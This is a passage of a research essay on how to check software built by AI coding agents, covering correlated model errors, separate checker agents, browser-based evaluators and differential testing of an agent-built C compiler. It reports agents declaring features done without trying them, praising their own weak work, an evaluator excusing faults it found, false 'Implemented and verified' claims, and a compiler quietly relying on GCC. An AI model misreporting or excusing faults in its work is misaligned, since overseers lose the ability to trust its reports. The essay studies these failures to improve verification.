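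About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. More than one programmer checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics rather than to the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. They also suggested that ordinary testing may remove the faults peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones behind.

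### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment was too casual to count as evidence. They said that the programmers were students following no prescribed method, the program was small, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment with six versions, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. One of them also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a system failure whenever a majority of versions failed, even if those versions gave different wrong answers.

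*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* was published nearly five years after Knight and Leveson's first results. Their program versions had failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics' 64-page specification had also prescribed the algorithms, which left the versions little room to differ. Most tellingly, a NASA study of 20 further versions had also found that failures were not independent, and its team included one of the critics.

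The reply was less conclusive about larger programs. The programs tested had a few hundred lines, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that the result might not extend to other applications. They also didn't conclude that redundancy was useless. By the reply's figures, a vote among three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, a large improvement on the 0.07% average for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%.

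They answered the criticism that better testing would have removed the shared faults by arguing that people who write tests are likely to make the same errors as people who write programs.

### The experiment repeated with agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. The other 21 tended to fail on the same inputs. At least two failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

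The main fault was again geometrical. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. The smallest circle containing the points can be smaller than that, as it is when they lie almost in a line. The fault turned up in all three programming languages and in code from agents made by different companies. A rarer fault arose because the specification could mean either of two angles.

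Voting among three versions lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. The average somewhat overstates the benefit, because one bad version accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound versions would outvote it. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. Those that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419 for any trio, which suggests that voting barely reduced failures once two of the three versions shared the main fault.

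### How often models make the same error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a larger comparison, which covered 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not be more independent checkers.

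*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had twelve mostly older models write programs for 224 contest problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on edge cases 72% did. Voting among five programs from different models raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using different models therefore helped, but shared failures still prevented more than half of the possible gain.

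Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could have produced a correct answer to those problems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine model judges was 0.39. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation. For these nine judges, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

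Still, a checker's independence is only one of the things that determine how much it misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 10% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average they measured within model families using one method, both accept 4.2%. With 0.26, the average across families, both accept 3.3%. But if the model from the other family is weaker and accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 5.1%, so the more independent partner is the worse choice. In their own data, the switch to another family barely changed joint acceptance (9.8% within families and 8.9% across them),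 and with a second way of reading the models' judgments it rose slightly.

### A checker for three small services

These studies compare programs or answers. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared tests, which is closer to what a checker would do for an agent. Their builder, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a specification with ten requirements and a few visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, then revised both for up to five rounds.

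A checker using the same model with a fresh context then wrote tests in two phases. In the first phase, it saw the specification but not the program. Those tests were final. In the second phase, it read the program and added more tests, partly to catch small artificial faults that its existing tests had missed. When a test failed, the builder learned the input, the program's behaviour and the relevant requirement, but never saw the test's code. The builder could change the program or reject the complaint.

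There were three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Sion and April wrote the first, and two models from other companies wrote the other two. Each service had a correct reference program and seeded faults, with 46 faults across the three services. Each fault was a small edit to the reference program that the visible tests missed and a hidden set of tests caught. The score for a set of tests was the share of these faults it detected, averaged over five runs per service.

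| Tests written by | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All faults | Added tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | none |
| Checker, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 67,400 |
| Checker, program in view | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 76,400 |
| Checker, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 125,900 |
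| Another provider's checker, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 69,800 |

The two-phase checker did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, and the two tied on 34 (*p* = 0.006, corrected for testing two hypotheses). Sion and April registered this comparison before running the experiment. The loans service contributed nothing to the difference, because the builder and the same-model checker caught the same 14 of its 15 faults in every run.

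In the payments service, each payment request carries a key so that a customer who retries after a lost connection doesn't pay twice. The specification ties the key to the user. One seeded fault tied it to the login session instead, so a retry after logging in again would allow a second payment. The builder's programs handled such retries correctly every time, but its tests never included one. Over five runs, the builder's tests missed this fault and a similar one all ten times, while the checker caught them six times.

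All 15 of the builder's programs passed the hidden tests, so the checker had no faults to find in them. Its extra tests would have helped only if a later change had broken something. The builder also didn't misread a specification in any run that could be checked with the hidden tests, so the experiment didn't test whether the checker would catch a misreading or share it. Sion and April acknowledge that the only failure they observed was tests that left out behaviour the program already got right.

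When the checker saw the program from the start, it did nearly as well as it did with both phases, at about 60% of the added cost. But the program was correct in that condition. When Konstantinou and colleagues showed models faulty programs, the models often wrote tests that copied the faults. The first phase exists to guard against this, so it might have helped much more in an experiment with faulty programs.

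The other provider's checker, GPT-5.5, did worse than the same-model checker on 13 faults and better on none. This isn't evidence against using a different provider in general, because the study compared only one pair of models and can't separate the effect of provider from that of ability. GPT-5.5 also used just over half as many tokens. A weaker checker can easily miss more faults even if it is more independent, as the formula above shows.

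### False alarms

If a program could be released only when every test passed, the two-phase checker's tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs, while the builder's own tests would have blocked none.

Of the 323 checker tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid, 282 had failed because of a defect in the software that ran them. The software called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed arguments crashed, whatever program it was testing. In one run the builder diagnosed the problem itself and rightly left its program unchanged. Since the scoring excluded invalid tests, the defect had, if anything, made the checker look worse at finding faults than it was. When Sion and April ran the excluded tests properly, the two-phase checker did better than the builder on 11 faults, and the builder did better on none.

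With the defect corrected, the rule still blocked eight correct programs. Depending on the condition, 0.7% to 2.3% of the checkers' tests had false oracles, meaning that they rejected the correct reference program. That rate is low, but one false oracle is enough to block a release. When only tests that the reference program passed were counted, the rule blocked two programs. Both failed tests that required support for passwords with unencodable characters, a point the specification left open. A team writing new software has no reference program to filter its tests this way, so it should expect such a rule to block closer to eight out of 15. Sion and April recommend giving a person the disputed tests and the builder's objections instead of only a verdict.

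### When the builder is wrong

The results are much less encouraging for builders that do make mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten current models 280 series of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent started each request from the code it had left after the previous one, without being told whether that code was right. On average, the models completed 51% of the series.

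Each model then reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of work without being told which model had written them. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one by the same model. The reviewers judged about 53% of the pieces correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work.

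These results differ from Sion and April's partly because the two studies used different faults. Sion and April's seeded faults were edits to a correct program, in places a careful reader of the specification might think to test. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, an agent had already judged the faulty work finished, so the easily noticed faults were mostly gone. The same is true in practice for a fresh-context checker that sees work only after the builder's tests pass. The models also tended to fail on the same series. On first attempts, all ten failed to complete the same 16% of the series, about 45 of them, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their failures were independent. Some of these failures may be due to the specifications, which a model wrote from the projects' tests and no person had reviewed.

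A little outside information did help. When the agent was told only that its work had failed the hidden tests, and had one chance to repair it, completion rose from 51% to 59%, but the repairs also broke working behaviour more often.

Reviewers did better in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), where a separate, inexpensive critic raised agents' accuracy by up to 9.5 points on one benchmark and 6.6 on another, adding at most 25% to the cost. The best self-checking method gained 6.0 and 6.2 points and cost more. Critics that read the requirements and the changes also did better than critics that read the agent's whole work record, which supports keeping the builder's reasoning away from the checker. These gains are compatible with Cuadron and Gupta's near-random reviews, because a critic that catches a modest share of errors can still be worth its cost if the agent corrects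 them and doesn't act on too many false complaints.

### More readers of the same documents

Krentsel and colleagues accept that additional reviewers can catch ordinary defects, suspicious shortcuts and invented dependencies. But they argue that reviewers who work from the same requirements, environmental assumptions and tests bring no new evidence about what people want or what conditions the software will face. If the specification of a key-value store leaves out something its users need, adding reviewers who read the same specification provides no more access to those users.

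In one example from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark for code-reviewing agents, every model approved a faulty change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. The models were misled by a code comment and the change's description, which both stated what a condition was supposed to do rather than what it did. Running the code might have exposed the difference, but the reviewers executed code in only about 8% of their steps. Across the benchmark, they opened the faulty file 96% of the time but identified the fault 56% of the time.

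The objection applies more to some misunderstandings than to others. If the specification is clear and the builder misreads it, a second reader may well read it correctly, and the documents are enough to settle the matter. A second reader can also draw on general knowledge. A human reviewer caught the key-value store's shortcut that way, and a model could in principle have done the same. Mistakes about facts specific to one organisation or deployment are harder to catch, because those facts may be in neither the documents nor the model's training data.

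A checker can also notice that the documents don't settle a question. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the specification for documents and payments. The same-model checker that saw only the specification asked about an empty payment key in eight of ten runs, and about ignoring case in letters outside the basic English set in seven. Neither point was ever raised by the builder, the other provider's checker, or the same-model checker that could see the program from the start. Presumably an open question looks settled when the program already handles it one way.

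These questions reveal part of the requirement gap, but another agent's guess would not close it. Someone with authority over the service has to say whether an empty key is valid. No checker asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, though the specification left that out too. For the environment gap, the checker needs new observations, which it can get by using the running program, as a separate evaluator does with a web app in the next case.

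## An app-building agent whose work is tried out in a browser

A web app usually consists of a page in the user's browser, a program on a server and a database. Tests can show that each part works even when the app as a whole doesn't. SAM's *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work* reports such a case on its own open-source platform, where a user describes a task in a chat box and an AI agent carries it out. The developers had made eight sets of changes, with 828 passing tests and an automated reviewer for each set, but users still couldn't get an agent to work on a task. Submitting one task through the chat box would have exposed the fault.

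Anthropic's engineers ran into similar trouble when they had agents build whole apps unattended. They first gave the builder a browser, and later gave one to a separate evaluator.

### Features marked complete too early

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with projects too long for one session. A harness is the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and decides when it starts and stops. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so a long build may take many sessions, each with no memory of the last. When asked to build something like a copy of Anthropic's chat website, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to attempt everything at once and reach the text limit with a feature half built. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the app existed and declare the job done.

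To prevent this, a first agent expanded the request into more than 200 features, each with steps for trying it out, and marked them all as failing. The steps for the "New Chat" button were to open the main page, click the button and check that a new conversation appeared, with a welcome screen and an entry in the sidebar.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic engineers, describe the later sessions in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. In each session, the agent read the progress notes, started the app, checked that it ran and picked one failing feature. After building the feature, the agent tried it with Puppeteer, a tool that lets a program control a web browser. It saved the code and marked the feature as passing only if the trial succeeded.

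The engineers had seen agents declare features complete without trying them under realistic conditions. Berkowitz reports in *How Anthropic Builds Smarter Long-Running AI Agents Inspired by Human Engineering* that browser testing greatly improved reliability, though Anthropic put no number on the improvement. The builder was still checking its own work, since it chose what to click, judged the result and updated the list of passing features.

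### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, begins with two problems that earlier harnesses had not solved. The apps often looked impressive but had real bugs when somebody used them, and agents praised their own work even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

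The first experiments were on the visual design of web pages. An evaluator opened each page with Playwright, another tool for controlling browsers, and scored its design quality, originality, craft and functionality. It then wrote a critique for the builder, and the two repeated this for 5 to 15 rounds, taking up to four hours. The scores generally rose before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first versions, made before any critique, were better than pages by a model that hadn't seen the scoring criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the builder what good design meant.

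The harness for complete apps had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification. Rajasekaran told it to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would carry over into everything built on it. A builder worked through the specification one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. After each sprint, an evaluator used the running app as a user would, tested the API that connects the page to the server, and inspected the database. The last two checks matter because a page can display a new item that the server never stored.

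### Agreeing on what "done" means

Before each sprint, the builder proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator could object that the plan was too ambitious, the tests were too weak or some edge cases were missing. The two agents exchanged files until they agreed, before the builder wrote any code. In one project, a game maker, they agreed on 27 criteria for the third sprint, which covered the level editor.

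The evaluator then tested the running app against each criterion and graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the builder received a detailed account of what was wrong.

Settling the criteria first keeps the finished code from influencing them, as it influenced the tests in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments. Specific criteria also help the builder see what to fix, whereas broad criteria tend to produce broad complaints, as Prabaker and Wilson note.

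But all three agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and none consulted the user. Their criteria could therefore rest on a shared misunderstanding of the one-sentence request. Trying the app in a browser is only partly an outside check, because the agents still decide what results to expect from the real browser and database.

### Two game makers

Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent, with both using Claude Opus 4.5. Both received a one-sentence request for a program for making retro two-dimensional games. The program had to include a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects), behaviours for the game's characters, and a mode for playing the games. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* gives the times and costs.

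| | Single agent | Planner, builder and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Starting point for the builder | The one-sentence request | A specification with 16 features in ten sprints |
| Result in play mode | Characters appeared but did not respond | The user could move a character and play |

The single agent's app looked plausible at first. It had a drawing canvas, a palette and a live preview, and its play mode had characters, a score and a health display. But the arrow keys and the space bar did nothing. The connection between the characters' definitions and the code that ran the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

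The full harness produced a playable game with a better sprite editor and an assistant that generated levels on request. But a character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked one of the generated levels. Like the single agent's app, this one did not make clear that users should create sprites and characters before filling a level. Anthropic attributes this last fault to the model's weak sense of how people use products, which an evaluator based on the same model would probably share.

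The evaluator found faults that ordinary tests had missed. One was in the order of the server's routes, which match web addresses to the code that handles them. FastAPI, the framework the app used, takes the first route that fits, so a general route listed too early can capture requests meant for a more specific one. The faulty order passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, but could have broken the app in real use. A test that calls the handling code directly skips the routes that a click in the browser would go through. The evaluator also found a logical error that affected the delete key.

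The comparison is weak evidence for the harness as a whole. Rajasekaran describes only this one pair of runs in detail and judged both apps personally. If each design produced a playable game half the time, one pair of runs in four would give this result.

For $200, the single agent could have made 22 attempts. If only 10% of its attempts produced a playable game (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Somebody would still have to find a working game among the 22, and the quickest way would be to open each one and press the arrow keys.

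### A lenient evaluator

The evaluator needed a lot of work before it was useful. In early runs, it identified real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the app. It also tested superficially and missed edge cases. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that differed from a person's, and rewrote the instructions to correct them. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tried thoroughly.

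Trying out an app in a browser is little help if the evaluator sees a fault and excuses it, as the evaluator here still tended to do. The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, which saw only finished work, were often lenient too. Keeping the builder's reasoning from the evaluator may help. Prabaker and Wilson's team tried showing the evaluator the builder's full record of its work, but preferred to pass on only a structured summary, because the evaluator could pick up the builder's mistaken confidence.

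The tuning also makes the two game makers harder to compare, because it put a person's judgments about earlier apps into the evaluator's instructions, and the same person then judged the results. Some of the harness's advantage may have come from that person's experience, which the single agent did not have.

### A stronger builder

Rajasekaran next tried to simplify the harness. Removing many parts at once gave worse results and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran then removed one at a time. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which could build for more than two hours without dividing the work into sprints. The evaluator now checked the app only after the builder had finished, and sent it back if necessary.

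The simplified harness built a browser-based music production program in about four hours for $124. The builder did some testing before handing the app over, but the evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, though the specification required both. After the builder revised the app, the evaluator found that the record button changed when clicked but captured no sound.

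The evaluator could set a tempo, add a melody and build a drum track, but it couldn't hear the result. People who listened thought the app was well developed but the music was poor.

Anthropic concludes from these runs that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model can do reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, much of an app was near that limit, and the evaluator caught important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably, so the evaluator was unnecessary overhead for those parts, but it still helped with the harder ones.

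This is an engineer's impression from a few builds, but the reasoning is sound, since a check can't find faults in work that has none. It is harder to apply, because nobody knows beforehand which parts a model will get right. For example, a model that built most of a music program left the record button unfinished, though that sounds like an easy part.

A small test with newer models is consistent with the finding for easy work. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) ran 64 jobs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. One harness required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify, while the other gave it a command line and let it decide how to work. On ordinary tasks, such as fixing a bug or converting a file, both harnesses succeeded every time, and the less restrictive one cost 13% to 17% less. The harnesses also differed in their tools and time limits, so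 the required verification may account for only part of the extra cost.

### A second agent or a running app

Anthropic's March design includes both a second agent and access to the running app, and either could explain why the game it built worked. Comparing versions with both, each alone, and neither would separate their effects.

| | Checker sees only code and test results | Checker also uses the running app |
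|---|---|---|
| Builder checks its own work | Ordinary self-testing | Anthropic's November design |
| Second agent checks the work | Automated code review, as at SAM | Anthropic's March design |

The existing accounts support different conclusions about how much it matters to use the running app and how much it matters to have a second agent. Prabaker and Wilson treat the running app as decisive, because the evaluator launched the game and tried to play it. But apps from earlier harnesses still had real bugs, and the builder in the November design already used a browser, which suggests that the second agent mattered too. SAM's reviewers were separate from the builder and still missed a fault that using the app would have revealed. None of these is a controlled comparison. Anthropic also added the planner and the agreed criteria between November and March, and neither of its accounts specifies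 whether the single agent in the game comparison could open a browser.

A better experiment would run all four arrangements with the same model, specification, criteria and spending limit. People who didn't know which arrangement had produced each app would then try to complete tasks that no agent had seen. If a builder with a browser did as well as a second agent with one, the benefit would come from trying the running app rather than from adding a second agent. If a second agent that only reviewed the code did as well as one with a browser, the browser would be unnecessary. The apps should range from easy to hard, since Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that the differences will be smaller on easy ones.

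Such an experiment would be expensive. It takes roughly 40 runs of each arrangement to reliably distinguish one that produces a working app 80% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time. At $200 a run, 40 runs of the full harness would cost $8,000.

Researchers have made similar comparisons for other parts of a harness. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) kept the basic loop fixed and varied planning, the available tools and the handling of long histories across 176 matched settings. Planning improved the accuracy of weaker models, but for stronger ones it mainly saved money. Anthropic likewise found that the evaluator's value depended on the model, but Wang's study didn't vary who checked the work.

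Controlled measurements are otherwise scarce. Zaninotto (2026) examined 246 code repositories and 57 publications for *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* and found only one result that seemed properly measured. In that test, one model attempted the same 25 tasks in eight harnesses, with success rates from 68% to 88%. The best and worst of the eight differed by only five tasks, so chance could account for a good part of the gap.

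### Looking at an app and using it

Other developers' experience suggests that how an agent uses the app matters as much as whether it can see the app. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent that built something, ran a few quick checks, took a screenshot and declared the work done. Meiklejohn then opened the result, clicked around and found a part that didn't work. The agent fixed that part, and the cycle began again. A screenshot of the single agent's game maker would have shown the characters and the score, but not that the arrow keys didn't work.

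Having many tests doesn't guarantee that anyone has tried the main function either. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, reports an app with 154 tests, none of which covered its central use. In *How to Make Your Coding Agent Check Its Work in the Browser*, Ogbemudia (2026) was still complaining in October 2026 about agents that reported page changes as "Implemented and verified" when nobody had opened the page.

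For everyday work, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* now recommends the simpler arrangement, in which engineers give the builder itself a browser or screenshot tool and a measurable target, such as a page that matches a supplied picture. The March harness was an expensive experiment, and Prabaker and Wilson consider the full version suited mainly to new projects. On an existing product, the evaluator would have to learn the product's technology and design conventions.

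A browser can also supply error messages and measurements. In Prabaker's work with Opus 4.6, the agent read the browser's error log and its record of failed network requests. The developer Simon Willison watched Anthropic's Claude Fable add its own measuring code to a page while examining a text box. The code sent the widths of the box and its contents to a small local server, which saved them in a file for the agent to read. From these widths, the agent can tell whether the contents overflow the box without having to judge a picture. However, somebody has to make sure that the added code doesn't stay in the page.

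Agents also miss things that a person at the screen would see. They usually receive occasional screenshots, so they can miss a fault that appears only briefly between two of them. Without special software, they also can't tell when the browser has opened a small pop-up window asking for confirmation. The pop-up blocks the page, so the agent's next commands hang or return obscure errors. Nous Research's *Browser CDP Supervisor* tracks open pop-ups and lets the agent answer them.

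In another case, the fault was in the testing setup. *superpowers chrome v3.0.0* (2026) describes an agent that was running a Google search when its tab seemed to move to a different site by itself. The software had connected it to the same copy of the browser as a second agent, which had loaded that site. An evaluator sharing a browser this way could blame the app for something another agent did.

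Even when an agent can use an app properly, some questions about the app are still left to people. Corwin (2026), in *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, describes a game that agents on several computers work on around the clock, completing about eight sets of changes a day. Claude Fable 5 built a campaign for the game and then played it, but Corwin still plays for about an hour a night, partly to find out whether the game is fun.

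## Using an existing program as the standard of correctness

An agent building a new app has to decide what the app should do in each situation, but an agent replacing an old program, or building a compatible rival to one, can run the existing program and see what it does. Testers call this differential testing. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described its use on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, and thought it especially important when new software has to behave exactly like the software it replaces.

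### Comparing two programs

The tester first puts both programs in the same starting state, for example by giving each its own copy of a database, and then runs them on the same input. The tester compares their outputs and their side effects, such as the files they write or the messages they send. If everything matches, the tester tries another input. If something differs, the tester cuts the input down to the shortest one that still produces the difference, and then works out which program is wrong.

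Suppose an agent is rewriting a bank's withdrawal program. The old program lets customers withdraw more than they have for a $5 fee, but the agent assumes it refuses such requests.

| Balance, withdrawal | Result the agent's test expects | New program | Old program |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500, $125 | Approved, $375 left | Approved, $375 left | Approved, $375 left |
| $0, $0 | Approved, $0 left | Approved, $0 left | Approved, $0 left |
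| $100, $101 | Refused, $100 left | Refused, $100 left | Approved, −$6 left |

The new program passes all the agent's tests because their expected results come from the same wrong assumption as the code. The comparison exposes the mistake in the last row. To find it, the tester doesn't need to know about the fee and only has to try an amount over the limit. *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026), a guide for programmers from CodeReport Global, includes such an amount among its sample cases, along with an ordinary amount and zero.

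The final balance matters as well as the answer. If the agent had known about overdrafts but not about the fee, both programs would have approved the withdrawal, and only the balances (−$1 and −$6) would have differed. Each program also needs its own copy of the account. If they shared one, the second program would start its first case with the $375 left by the other program, and the tester would see a difference that wasn't caused by a fault.

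When an existing program supplies the expected results, nobody has to work them out by hand, so running millions of inputs becomes practical. Somebody still has to investigate the differences between the two programs' outputs. McKeeman describes the method as using computer time in place of human effort.

### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C in early 2026, without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens of text and produced 140 million. The project cost just under $20,000.

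Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback for the agents, because he thought a poor check would lead them to solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote checks for open-source programs. Agents could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because they would otherwise spend hours on testing. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents.

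The compiler had hundreds of separate tests, so each of the 16 agents could work on a different failure. Once it passed 99% of them, each agent took a different open-source program to compile. The agents got stuck when they moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling the kernel was a single pass-or-fail test, so they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

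### Locating a fault by mixing compilers

Carlini's solution used GCC, an established C compiler that can build the kernel. A compiler translates each source file in a large C program separately, and a linker joins the results. Compilers for the same kind of processor follow shared conventions for how functions call each other, so a single program can combine files translated by two compilers.

Carlini's new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agent could look for the bug in other files. If it broke, the test recompiled some of the selected files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the files that could contain the bug.

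A hypothetical example shows why this let the agents work in parallel. Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler gets 10 of them wrong. A kernel built entirely with the new compiler fails every time, probably at the same place. If each agent instead uses the new compiler on only 50 random files, its selection contains no bad files about 60% of the time and exactly one about 32% of the time, so different agents usually find different faults. An agent with one bad file among its 50 can find it in about six builds by halving the number of possible files each time.

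Halving doesn't work when two files are fine separately but break the kernel together, because each half may contain one of them and then both halves work. Carlini found such pairs using delta debugging, which removes smaller and smaller groups of files for as long as the failure remains.

The test here is whether the kernel works. The bank's tester could compare the two programs' outputs directly, but two correct compilers often translate the same file into different instructions. The files compiled by GCC are almost certainly right, so if the kernel fails, the fault is probably in the others. This check is fairly coarse, because a badly translated file could pass if the trial never used the affected code.

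The agents' compiler could eventually build a working kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It still failed on some other projects, and the code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, were still buggy, and fixes and new features frequently broke things that had worked.

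On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and its code for that stage must fit into 32 KB. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 KB, so it uses GCC for that stage. Carlini calls this cheating. The kernel starts properly, so checking only the result would not have revealed the use of GCC.

### Testing the compiler with random programs

The compiler did much worse on randomly generated programs. Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, examined it with Csmith and YARPGen, two random C program generators from his research group. In tests that another user had posted, it had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, meaning that the compiled programs ran but did something other than what their source code specified.

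Csmith relies on differential testing because it can't predict what its programs should print, whereas YARPGen can and so needs no second compiler. Regehr ran YARPGen, shortened each failing program to a few lines, and gave it to OpenAI's Codex, with two established compilers, GCC and LLVM, as references. One of these short programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and prints the whole-number result, which should be 1,119,164,001. The number being divided is too large for C's ordinary signed integers but fits in an unsigned one, and many of the bugs came from confusing these two types.

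Regehr thought most of the bugs were basic mistakes a person would make by writing a compiler without reading the C standard closely. He would not expect such errors in a serious compiler. The existing test suites and the kernel had not exposed them.

After 11 repairs to the compiler, YARPGen ran about 200,000 tests overnight without finding another miscompiled program, and Csmith then found none in about 200,000 more. Regehr had used only YARPGen to find the bugs, so the clean result from Csmith suggests that the repairs were general. He had thought it quite possible that the compiler would be too specialised to its original tests for a few repairs to help.

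With no failures in 200,000 independent tests, the failure rate is very probably below about 1 in 67,000 (a common rule divides 3 by the number of tests). But that limit applies only to the kind of programs the tool generates. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, whose original version did not use text strings or numbers with a fractional part. A compiler could get every such number wrong and still pass. Regehr has no doubt that more basic bugs remain outside the two tools' range.

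Retesting on the same inputs gives even less assurance about new ones. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) compared three versions of another agent-built C compiler with Clang on the same 100 Csmith programs. All six miscompiled programs eventually passed, which shows that the repairs worked on those six, but it doesn't show how often the compiler would fail on 100 new programs.

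Random inputs can also seem irrelevant, and McKeeman reports that developers often dismissed failures from generated tests with "Nobody would do that". Yang and colleagues argue that unusual code matters because people who write operating systems or embedded software often depend on it. It makes sense for an agent with limited time to start with inputs that real users send and then add random ones.

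### Differences that are not faults in the new program

Sometimes two programs give different results and both are right. The C standard leaves the effect of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and a compiler may do anything with them. Yang and colleagues therefore designed Csmith to generate programs with only one valid meaning. These programs are meant to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and not to depend on 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler. Codex went badly wrong on one of Regehr's shortened programs because the shortening had introduced undefined behaviour. Regehr noticed and discarded the repair, but an agent working alone might have kept it.

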